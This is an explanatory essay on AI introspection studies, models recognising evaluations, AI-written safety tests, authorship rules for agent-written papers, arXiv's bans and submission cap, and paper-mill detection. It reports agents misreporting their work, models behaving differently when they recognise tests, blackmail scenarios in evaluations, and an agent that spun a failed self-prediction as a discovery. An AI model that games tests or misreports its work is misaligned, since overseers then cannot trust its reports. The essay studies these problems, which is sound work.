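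Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual.

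Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used, because it is not available outside Anthropic. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could name an injected word and still copy the sentence it was reading, so it did not simply confuse the injection with the text. It is unknown whether Singh and colleagues' prompt would mislead this version.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open model, detects an injection. One set of internal features produces "no" as the default answer, and other features respond to the injection and suppress that default. A simple bias towards answering yes is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a circuit like this might still be a general detector of unusual states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports a causal link between hidden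 states and reports, because the models' reports changed when the researchers altered the hidden states and left the visible text alone.

These experiments suggest that models have some narrow kinds of self-knowledge. Models can sometimes detect a disturbance in their own activations, and with training they can predict some of their responses. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give random weights to different factors in a decision, and the models then reported the weights fairly accurately. These results don't show that a model can reliably report how often it lies or breaks rules. An agent that studies a commercial model through its public interface usually can't see or change the model's activations, so it can't run the strongest of these tests.

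### Does it matter where the words came from?

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asks how models learned to make first-person statements. She used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with published training data and intermediate versions. Training starts with pretraining on a huge amount of text. OLMo 2 then went through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers its trainers prefer.

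The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining text. In Dolma, the collection used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example conversations that people selected to teach the model how an assistant talks, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens. The model's standard denial of having feelings or consciousness therefore reflects which conversations people selected.

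The finished OLMo 2 model was also inconsistent. It said no in 23 of 25 samples when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 samples, including walks by a river and a jog through a park. Some of these prompts invite fiction, so the fairest comparison uses the same set of questions about inner life, asked either directly or after telling the model that it has none. Its denials rose from 58.8% when asked directly to 92.0% after being told this.

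Šekrst concludes that these statements, whether they claim or deny consciousness, are not admissible as evidence about the model's inner states. To be admissible, a report would have to stay the same when the question is framed differently, and "I" would have to refer to the model throughout. In addition, either developers must not have deliberately made the statement the model's default at any stage of training, or an experiment must have shown that the statement depends on an internal state that researchers can identify without relying on the model's reports about it.

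Even on Šekrst's own account, then, the origin of a model's self-report is not enough to determine whether it is evidence about the model. A model that has only been pretrained meets the condition about origin, because nobody taught it a standard answer. Yet 74% of the pretrained OLMo 2's first-person statements about being an AI came when it was continuing a story about a chatbot, and such statements are very weak evidence about the model. People learn from others how to talk about pain, but their reports are still evidence because they change with the injury.

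Macar and colleagues provide a good test of the argument. They examined a larger and newer OLMo model at each stage of training. Before preference optimisation, the model could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Afterwards, it detected a moderate share of injections and hardly ever gave a false alarm. So preference optimisation, which made the model in Šekrst's study less likely to claim it was conscious, can also produce reports that depend on an internal state. The injected patterns came from ordinary prompts about words, so they also meet Šekrst's requirement for an independently identified state.

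Training can also hide accurate reports. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's internal direction linked to refusals, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Before the removal, Gemma had apparently been denying many injections that it had the information to report.

Given the training history, a model's fluent statement about its own state may have nothing to do with that state, so someone has to show that the two are connected. Šekrst tested only small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may answer more consistently. Her conditions are most useful for claims that nobody can check directly, such as claims about consciousness. Researchers can check a model's claim that it rarely gives in to pushback by measuring how often it does.

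### When agents experiment on themselves

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025), Szeider gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, then told them to do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. Seven of the 18 runs produced projects such as a new search algorithm, seven turned into philosophical reflection on the agent's own nature, and in the other four the agents ran experiments on themselves.

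One agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It wrote down that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it first reread its notes about itself. The agent called this a "fascinating result" and explained that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to consult those notes. It concluded that the action was consistent with its nature, and then made the next prediction easier by naming only a broad type of action.

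The agent had at least made a prediction that could be checked against the log. But after the prediction failed, the agent used its own account of its feelings to present the failure as a discovery, and there was no outside measure of the "internal pull". It predicted only one specific action and had no control for comparison. Another model with the same log, or a simple rule such as "the agent usually starts by reading its memory", might have predicted the action better.

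A convincing claim of self-knowledge has to rule out several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| An outsider could make the same prediction | Give another model the same information |
| The answer describes AI agents in general | Ask about a generic agent, and compare the answers with other models' behaviour |
| The result was luck | Fix the criterion for success in advance and repeat the test |
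| The wording produced the answer | Reword the question, including with a false assumption |
| The model reacts to anything unusual | Include odd prompts with no internal change |
| The model made up the explanation afterwards | Change the internal state and see whether the report changes |
| Training changed the behaviour | Measure the behaviour again after training |

Szeider's set-up also affected what the agents wrote. The prompt described them as existing "in cycles" and designed for exploration, and the operator told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerged when an agent was free to investigate. Three runs per model are too few to support his description of some models' behaviour as deterministic. A model that followed one pattern 70% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of following it in all three runs.

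Szeider then had each model continue from all 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a human's). Ratings given after the same history could range from 1 to 9, depending on the model. Changing only the history could also change a model's ratings. Grok 4's averaged 1.0 when it continued from its own histories but 9.3 when it continued from Claude Sonnet 4's.

### Models that recognise a test

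Measuring behaviour avoids many of these problems, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Newer commercial models did better than older ones from the same company.

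A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. Researchers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of about 9% for the share of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts with such remarks in one alignment evaluation, but the model could have recognised the test more often.

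The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% when it did not. Awareness may not have caused the difference, because some situations may be both safer and easier to recognise as tests. In one episode, a model noted that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the instruction.

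Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made misaligned actions more likely. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. One outside evaluator even declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

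In an evaluation by Blandfort and Pawar that included opportunities for blackmail, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no misaligned actions in any of the 24 conditions. The researchers could not tell whether the models had recognised the test or would also behave well outside one.

Another problem arises when an agent writes a safety test for a similar model or a copy of itself. The two models have learned from much of the same text and may share an idea of what a safety test looks like, so the agent might include cues that the other model easily recognises. It might also leave out kinds of pressure that it does not know would affect its own behaviour. In either case, the study could report that the model behaves well when it has only done so in a test that it recognised or found easy.

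There is little direct evidence on this. The closest comes from Li and colleagues, who had six models judge how test-like transcripts of real use seemed, with responses written by each of the six. Ratings depended on which model had written the responses, and every judge found those of Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. But judges rated transcripts from their own model family almost the same as those from other families, averaging 0.498 for their own and 0.521 for the others. This is weak evidence against the idea that models easily recognise their relatives' writing. It does not settle the question, because the models had written responses to users, not tests.

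Blandfort and Pawar give a stronger reason to distrust AI-written tests. They had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios to predict how models would behave in existing ones. For the evaluation that included blackmail, scenarios based on a short description predicted the models' behaviour quite well, with a correlation of +0.56. When GPT-5.5 also saw the original prompts, the correlation fell to +0.27. It copied the email inbox and the general format but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. In the original version of a scenario about letting somebody die, models took misaligned actions up to 85% of the time in some conditions, but they behaved well in nearly all the new versions.

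## Who answers for a paper that an agent wrote

When a safety test turns out to have been too easy, somebody has to explain how it worked and correct the paper that reported it. This is usually the job of the paper's authors, who also get the credit that helps researchers win jobs and grants. An agent can do most of the work that normally earns that credit, but journals and preprint servers do not accept that it can take responsibility for answering questions about the paper or for correcting or retracting it, so a person has to.

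### The rules on AI authors

*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, recommends that journals require every author to contribute substantially to the idea, design, data or analysis, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Being accountable means making sure that questions about the paper's accuracy or integrity are properly investigated and answered. One author, called the corresponding author, deals with the journal and should remain available after publication to respond to criticism and supply data.

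ICMJE bars chatbots from the byline because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. People who use AI must tell the journal at submission and describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. Within the paper, they report writing help in the acknowledgements and any data collection, analysis or figure-making in the methods section, so an agent-authored study would need disclosures in both sections.

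ICMJE added a section on AI in January 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that authors should name the AI tool they used and what they used it for, and should not cite an AI as an author. Its *Use of AI by Authors* says that failure to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Its *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked.

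The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and retractions, had already taken much the same position. COPE (2023) also argued that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements because it is not a legal entity. The human authors are liable for any breach of ethics, including in the parts an AI produced.

arXiv's rules are shorter. Authors must report significant use of generative AI in whatever way is standard in their field, and they may not list an AI as an author, which is why Lawsen had to take "C. Opus" off his paper. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, however they were produced.

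### Responsibility without authorship

These rules are based on the argument that an author must be able to answer for the work and an AI can't. But answering for work can mean explaining it or bearing the consequences, and an agent can often explain it. If the agent has its trace log, it may be better able to explain why it dropped an experiment than the person who typed the prompt, though somebody would have to check the explanation against the log.

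A model can't bear the consequences of a careless study, because it has no career to damage and no money to lose. A year's ban on Claude would not harm the model, and whoever had run the study could submit the next one with another model. The agent may also be unavailable for questions, since its session ends when the paper is finished and the developer may later withdraw the model.

This is a good reason to require a person who answers for the paper, but a weaker reason to call that person the author. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) tried naming an AI as the author instead. They invented an AI academic called Rachel So, set up a Google Scholar profile, and published papers on AI and academic publishing under that name. They put the papers on an ordinary website because journals and preprint servers do not allow AI authors. Within six months of the first paper, a bachelor's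 thesis had cited Rachel So's work and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* had invited Rachel So to be a reviewer, which the team declined.

Each paper stated that Rachel So was an AI scientist, but the Google Scholar profile did not. The team thinks the student who cited the work probably did not know that an AI had written it. Somebody who finds a paper through a search result or another paper's reference list can easily miss a disclosure inside it. The standard statement also named no person who would answer for mistakes, so a reader who found an error could not learn from it whom to contact.

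Monperrus and colleagues accept that AI systems cannot bear responsibility for papers. They want publishers to record who contributed the ideas separately from who answers for them. People would keep their ORCID iDs, the standard identifiers for researchers, and AI systems would get a different kind of identifier. Monperrus and colleagues compare undisclosed AI work to ghost authorship, in which someone does much of the work on a paper but is not named as an author.

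A literal reading of the ICMJE conditions can leave a paper with no eligible author. The agent does not qualify because it cannot be accountable. A person who gave it a topic and waited for the paper probably does not qualify either, because general supervision of a research group is not enough for authorship. The ICMJE still holds humans responsible for the submission, but the person who takes that responsibility may have to overstate their contribution to be listed as an author.

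Human bylines can also hide a source of error that several papers share. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, editors cannot assume that an author's earlier work is valid once one of their papers is found to be fraudulent, and they may ask the author's institution to vouch for that work. If an agent invented the data, the equivalent would be to check the agent's other papers, but those could have a hundred different human authors, and nobody could find the papers from their bylines. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents misreport their work far more often than others, so readers have good reason to want to know which agent did the work.

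Human names sometimes clearly belong on a paper. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designed three psychology studies, prepared the online recruitment, analysed the data and wrote the manuscripts. It took about 17 hours and $114 per study, plus about $4,500 for the 288 participants. The system could have launched the data collection itself, but the researchers checked the settings and launched it by hand, with approval from an ethics committee. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout, so if something had gone wrong, participants could have reached people with the authority to stop the study.

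The paper about the system has seven authors, all human, who would also have to answer questions about decisions that the system made. For the third study, the system calculated that it needed 566 participants, but it reused the data from the first study, in which only 277 people had given usable answers. It reported negligible relationships between the abilities it compared. A reader might reasonably ask why the system went ahead with about half the intended sample, and whether the study could have detected a small effect.

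A signature can also promise more checking than took place, as with the code that the human author of *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* did not fully review. Whoever signed the three FARS papers on arXiv took full responsibility for every number after only a brief check. Even careful people miss things. According to the acknowledgements of *Project Rachel*, the human authors reviewed and approved everything that Claude had drafted. Yet the abstract gives the number of Rachel So's papers as more than ten, the text gives it as 13, and the table lists 16. (The table may simply be newer than the text.)

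Such a signature has some value, because people who are held responsible for mistakes they did not look for have a reason to look. But this works only if somebody is likely to notice the mistakes and the penalty matters to the signer. Checking also gets harder as output rises, because nobody can properly check papers as fast as FARS produces them. arXiv now limits each submitter to two new papers a month, under a policy that *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced in October.

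### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors will receive a one-year ban if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. He reasoned that once arXiv finds such evidence, it can't trust anything else in the paper. FlowingData reproduced the wording of the announcement and complained that it belonged on arXiv's own site.

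He gave two kinds of example. One is a hallucinated reference, which cites a work that does not exist. The other is a leftover comment from the model to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative figures with real ones.

Authors are responsible for ordinary errors too, but those do not lead to a ban, because somebody can check a calculation carefully and still get it wrong. It is much harder to believe that anybody read a paper and left in an instruction to replace the data. A hallucinated reference is slightly weaker evidence that nobody read the paper, since a person could read every word without looking up every citation, but it shows that nobody checked that reference.

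arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint about papers that are already public, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. A moderator who finds the evidence cannot impose the ban alone. The Next Web reported that a section chair has to confirm it and that authors can appeal.

It is less clear how an appeal against a ban works. arXiv's *Appealing a moderation decision* describes the general procedure, which is for authors whose papers moderators have declined or moved to another category. Authors explain why arXiv should reconsider, and an appellate moderator usually decides within two weeks. If the appeal fails, the decision is final and the authors get no detailed feedback. In unusual cases the section chair may check whether moderators followed the procedure, but will very rarely overrule them on the content. If appeals against bans follow the same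 route, an unusual case could go back to the chair who confirmed the ban.

Dietterich said that after the year-long suspension, a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before the author can post it on arXiv. Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier in July, in which authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work first only in some cases, depending on why it suspended them. The restriction typically ends after three such papers. The difference matters a lot in fields where people read preprints long before the journal versions come out.

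The penalty normally applies to all co-authors who agreed to be on the paper. Adding somebody's name without their knowledge is itself serious misconduct, and Sigurdsson said arXiv would generally refer it to the institutions involved. If a collaboration has thousands of members, arXiv would let it find and punish the member responsible, and might also suspend that person, but would not suspend everyone. Such cases do occur, and in some of them complete outsiders have put a collaboration's name on their papers.

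The most serious practical objection is that arXiv cannot enforce the ban at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites an estimate that thousands of arXiv papers with hallucinated references will appear each year. Software can flag suspicious references, but staff would still have to judge every case and handle the appeals. If arXiv punished only a few offenders to save work, the others would face too little risk to change their behaviour. Sigurdsson also says that even good detection tools soon go out of date, because the models improve and authors adapt.

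Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin is more positive. She told Times Higher Education that research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them, and she thinks the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell authorship on them. It may hurt the mills less than she hopes, because it applies to the customers named as authors, and a mill can find new customers.

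Even perfect enforcement would leave a larger problem, because an agent can easily remove the evidence that triggers a ban. The software behind Rachel So's papers guaranteed that every work they cited existed. The system that Wehr and colleagues describe looks up every reference in an online registry, and its papers averaged no hallucinated references. When the researchers removed the part that finds and stores papers, the average rose to six. A clean reference list used to be modest evidence that somebody had been careful, but with these systems it shows only that a program checked the references, and the experiment may still be nonsense.

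### Explaining the work or vouching for it

A journal or conference could also ask authors for evidence that they understand the paper, such as a video of one of them explaining the work. That would take more effort than a signature, and a poor explanation could embarrass the person who gave it. But an author could read out a script that an AI wrote, and viewers couldn't interrupt with a question.

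Understanding a paper is also a better check on theory than on experiments. An author who can explain each step of a proof has done much of the checking, but an author could give an excellent talk about an agent's experiment without ever discovering that the main result came from the wrong run. For a study of an AI model, a more useful video would show the author opening the raw outputs and tracing a headline number back to them.

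GenRxiv, an archive for research that AI wrote or helped to write, requires much less. Authors must be people with ORCID iDs, and they must confirm with each submission that they have reviewed the work and checked its accuracy. They don't have to say what the AI did, because GenRxiv considers them equally responsible regardless. The home page suggests a prompt they can use to have an agent read the submission guide and prepare the manuscript.

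That reasoning works for assigning blame but not for vetting. Whether Claude chose the test items doesn't change an author's responsibility, but it matters considerably to a reader deciding how much to trust a study of Claude. GenRxiv also can't tell an author who spent a week on the raw data from one who ticked a box. One advantage of its simple rule is that authors have no reason to understate the AI's role, as they would if editors or reviewers might hold it against them.

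### A false finding of safety

Suppose an agent running on a language model tests whether that model hides its mistakes from users. The agent writes a paper reporting that the model hid none in 200 conversations and concluding that the model is honest about its mistakes. A second team tries a different set of 200 conversations and finds that the model hid its mistakes in 30 of them.

Who has to act depends on where the paper appeared.

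| Rules | Who has to answer for the claim | What can happen if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | All the human authors, with the corresponding author handling criticism and requests for data | The journal's editor can retract the paper |
| COPE | All the human authors, including for the parts an AI produced | The editor can retract without their cooperation |
| arXiv | Everyone who signed | arXiv can note a concern beside the paper, or withdraw it if it broke arXiv's policies |
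| GenRxiv | The human author who promised to have checked it | The home page gives no penalty or procedure |

None of them accepts "the agent did it" as an excuse. The remedy the authors owe readers depends on how the mistake happened. If the agent counted conversations that never took place, the finding is unreliable and the paper needs a retraction. But the agent may have reported its 200 conversations accurately and made them too easy. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes a workflow, based on COPE's guidance, in which small errors that leave the conclusions intact call for a correction, and clear evidence that the findings are unreliable calls for a retraction. An accurate count with too broad a conclusion fits neither very well. The most useful remedy would be a new version that limits the claim to those 200 conversations and mentions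 the second team's result.

On arXiv, the authors can post such a version themselves, as Lawsen did. The one-year ban would not apply, because a false conclusion is not incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked the paper. If the authors did nothing, the claim could stay online indefinitely. A journal has more options. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains that COPE recommends an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers, when an investigation is likely to take several months. That would be valuable here, because people might be relying on the model's supposed honesty during the investigation.

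**If the operator is anonymous**, a journal can still retract the paper. Retraction Watch reports that COPE's 2025 guidelines recommend retraction when nobody can verify who wrote a paper or there are serious concerns about accountability, and that editors need not wait for uncooperative authors. But a retraction would not show whether the agent invented its conversations or chose easy ones. Settling that would take the logs, and no one would know whom to ask for them.

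arXiv expects authors to submit their own papers, but a ban on a false name does little if the same person can come back under another. New submitters do need an endorsement from an established author, according to The Next Web, which makes this harder. On a personal website there is no editor or moderator at all. Rachel So's papers were in that position until the researchers behind them came forward.

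Authors can also have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee who finds that a company's model is unsafe may want to publish without losing their job. A journal could keep the author's identity confidential and pass on questions, so that someone would still have to answer them. This would not satisfy the ICMJE rules as written, which call for authors to take responsibility publicly.

**If the operator works for the model's developer**, everybody knows whom to ask, but there is a conflict of interest because the company benefits when people believe its model is safe. The model cannot declare this conflict, as COPE pointed out, so the employees have to. Science Editor lists failure to disclose a major conflict among the grounds for retraction. Wehr and colleagues disclosed a similar conflict in their paper. Four of the seven authors were employees of Explore Science, which funded the work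 and owns the system. Readers who see such a declaration know to be careful, but they have no new way to check the result.

The conflict does the most harm when a study has to be investigated. Editors who doubt a researcher's work usually turn to the researcher's institution, which in this case is the company that sells the model. The company may also have the only copies of the logs and of the model version tested, just as only Anthropic could rerun Lindsey's experiments on the version of Claude he used. If the company published the study on its own website, no journal editor is involved and the company decides whether to correct it. An outside team could challenge the result much more easily if it had kept a full copy of the logs from the start.

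An operator with no connection to the developer can truthfully declare no competing interests, even if Claude designed the test, took it, marked the answers and wrote the paper. Under the ICMJE rules, readers would learn from the methods section which model did the work. But neither ICMJE nor COPE specifically requires authors to point out that the same model was also the one being tested, so readers would have to notice that themselves.

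## Screening submissions in bulk and the lessons of paper mills

Before anyone can challenge a paper like the one about 200 conversations, a preprint server has to decide whether to post it. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Its moderators are volunteers, and spending five minutes on each submission would have taken them almost 3,400 hours. They can only look for problems that are quick to spot in a manuscript or in the pattern of what people submit.

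### What arXiv checks before posting

arXiv's moderators are experts in their subjects who look at each paper after the author submits it and before it goes online. They check that it belongs on arXiv and in the category the author chose, that its sections, figures and references are in order, and that it contains original research of interest to the field. They can turn away a paper that plagiarises, misrepresents its data or needs a lot of revision. They do not referee papers or give feedback, and arXiv's policy does not ask them to run code or open raw data. A moderator will therefore notice invented results only if something in the text gives them away.

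arXiv also requires new authors to get an endorsement before submitting their first paper in a subject. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Now they generally need an established arXiv author in the field to vouch for them. The endorser should know the person or look at the paper, but arXiv doesn't expect endorsers to read it in detail or check that it is correct. The rule does little to stop researchers who already have a few papers on arXiv from submitting one written by an agent.

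Under a further rule, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, links the change to generative AI, which had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. The rule does not cover papers that report experiments, though these have also become cheap to produce. The coding agents Zhang and colleagues tested ran experiments and wrote them up for about $9 a paper.

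### The cap on submissions

The effort of writing a paper used to limit submissions to arXiv. Boboris explains that moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than a person could normally write. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026, it received about twice as many as in September 2024, and those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions grew fastest in the artificial intelligence category, rising more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

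Ma argues that the effort needed to produce a plausible paper used to be a rough filter on submissions. AI has reduced that effort much more than the effort needed to check a paper. Review is sustainable only while the community can manage the total work of checking, which is the work per paper multiplied by the number of papers. arXiv has little control over how much work each paper takes to check, so it has tried to limit the number of papers.

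arXiv's cap took effect on 1 October 2026 and limits each person to two new papers a month and three active submissions at once. In a statement that Gault (2026) quotes, Dietterich blames a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers and can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. arXiv also complains about "salami" papers, which split one study into several, and about dense papers written by AI.

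Under the cap, one person would need 83 months, almost seven years, to submit FARS's 166 papers. But 83 people could submit them in a single month, because the cap applies only to the person submitting a paper and not to the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A paper mill could also have its customers take turns.

In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years, so submissions showed no sign of slowing. But one month is limited evidence, and the total might have been higher without the cap.

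Avasthi thinks the cap penalizes the wrong people, because it holds up a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers an author withdraws before they appear do not, which encourages authors to hold back anything a moderator might dislike. Avasthi also defends narrow papers, because a negative result or a small change to a method can save another laboratory months of work, and preprint servers exist partly to let authors share them without a journal's approval.

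The complaint about targets is fair, because a limit on everybody is a crude remedy if a small group of authors causes most of the trouble. But to single out that group, arXiv would have to judge the quality of their papers, and it doesn't have enough people to do that. A limit on everybody only requires counting submissions.

Avasthi would prefer that arXiv quickly handle papers that link their claims to data, code, version histories and records of what AI tools did. The argument is that honest researchers produce these files anyway, and that faking them convincingly for thousands of papers would be hard. Agents weaken this argument because they produce such files automatically. FARS kept such files, and many of its papers still had integrity violations. The files showed that an agent had done some work, but somebody had to read them to find out whether the paper described that work correctly.

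### Two other approaches

bioRxiv and medRxiv, preprint servers for biology and medicine, have no general cap. In openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published in October, their operator says that they have yet to see the kind of deluge that other archives face. It reserves the right to limit how much particular authors submit. Staff use automated tools in screening, but people make every decision, and authors can appeal.

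The two servers require more of authors than arXiv does. Every author must be a verifiable human affiliated with an organisation that can respond to allegations of fraud. Authors who use AI must also help shape the work and contribute intellectually to its interpretation. Someone who only gave an agent a topic and let it produce the paper would probably fail that test if screeners found out. Screeners look for signs such as large numbers of fabricated references or a discussion section written entirely by AI. An agent with a good reference checker would leave fewer of these signs, so the requirement depends heavily on authors being honest about what they did.

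Requiring an affiliation gives the server somebody to contact, but it shuts out independent researchers. It also helps less when the affiliation is with the company whose model the paper is about.

SocArXiv, which covers the social sciences, went further. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI models, including papers that tested them. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause gave its moderators relief and time to write a policy. A ban on the whole subject would have kept out an agent's study of its own model, but also a careful human study showing that the agent was wrong.

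### How paper mills work

Journals had to deal with mass-produced papers long before agents could write them. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a study which found that paper mills account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. The mills' customers usually need publications to get a job or a promotion.

Mills also recruit people who can write. For Better Science (2025) published a conversation between the pharmacologist Csaba Szabo and a mill representative who went by "Julia". Julia said that most of the mill's clients had weak English and that the mill would pay Szabo to help them write and submit papers. One arrangement on offer involved choosing topics to suit the clients and then carrying out the experiments. Other mills pay journal editors to place their articles, according to Full Fact's *Paper Mills*.

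A single mill paper can look respectable. Investigators usually catch mills because producing papers in bulk means reusing text, pictures, study designs and people.

**Odd paraphrases.** Some mills copy published articles and use software to replace words with synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers will not find a match. The software also replaces technical terms, and Horizons gives the example of "unrefined information" for "raw data". In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) searched the scientific literature for several such phrases and found more than 860 publications that contained at least one, including 31 in a single journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Springer Nature now screens manuscripts for suspicious paraphrases, along with plagiarism, manipulated images and off-topic references. Searching for known phrases takes little effort and probably produces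 few false alarms, since hardly anyone would write "unrefined information" by accident.

For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye. They found problematic figures in 3.8%, and at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Many of these papers probably had nothing to do with paper mills, but when the same picture appears in papers by unrelated authors who report different experiments, a shared supplier is an obvious explanation. The University of Milan's *paper mills and review mills* credits Bik's work with helping to increase retractions and reports that some publishers now ask authors for their raw data.

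A paper mill can use a genuine study of one gene as a template, substitute a gene that nobody has studied, and sell the result as a new paper. Jennifer Byrne noticed such papers and worked with Cyril Labbé to search 12,000 articles on human genes automatically. Full Fact reports that they found wrong nucleotide sequences in 700 of them, or about 6%. A nucleotide sequence is a stretch of genetic code, and a program can look up whether it belongs to the gene that the paper names. Some of these errors could be honest mistakes. But a mill can't pass the check by improving its writing, because the program checks a fact rather than style.

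**Bursts of papers on one dataset.** The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) makes thousands of people's health records freely available. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers over a decade that used NHANES to link one factor, such as a nutrient, to one disease. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October. Many of the papers used only some of the available years or participants without a clear reason, and their authors did not correct for the number of links that people were testing. If researchers test 200 factors that have no effect, about ten will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance.

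Both the data and the author of such a paper can be real. Only the number of near-identical papers looks suspicious, and a referee reviewing one of them would not see the others.

Pesquisa FAPESP describes a method that looks for researchers with suspicious profiles instead of suspicious text. Its developers compared the results with Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers and found such researchers on 7.43% of 1,858 articles from 2020 to 2022. Journals retract papers for many reasons, so this doesn't mean the method misses 93% of mill papers. The figure also means little without knowing how often the method flags researchers who wrote sound papers.

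In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) identified 45 editors at *PLOS ONE* who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but about 30% of those it later retracted. They also collected more than 32,700 suspected mill papers and concluded that fraud is growing faster than efforts to correct it, according to Enago's *AI-Powered Paper Mills* (2025).

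Libraries and journals also watch for less dramatic signs. The checklist in HKU's *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 1* includes new ORCID iDs for every submission, departments that do not match the topic, and large changes to the author list during revision. Such changes can mean that someone sold a place on the paper, and some journals now forbid changes to the author list after submission. None of these signs proves much alone. A researcher who has moved department and added a colleague who helped with the revision could match two of them.

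### Why so many flagged papers are innocent

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about half of the papers it flags if most submissions are good. Suppose a server receives 40,000 papers in a month, 5% of them bad, and uses a detector that catches 90% of the bad papers but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 bad papers and 1,900 of the 38,000 good ones, so only about 49% of the 3,700 flagged papers are bad.

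The share of flagged papers that are bad is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all papers that are bad, s is the share of bad papers that the detector flags, and f is the share of good papers that it flags.

| Papers that are bad | Bad papers caught | Good papers wrongly flagged | Flagged papers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
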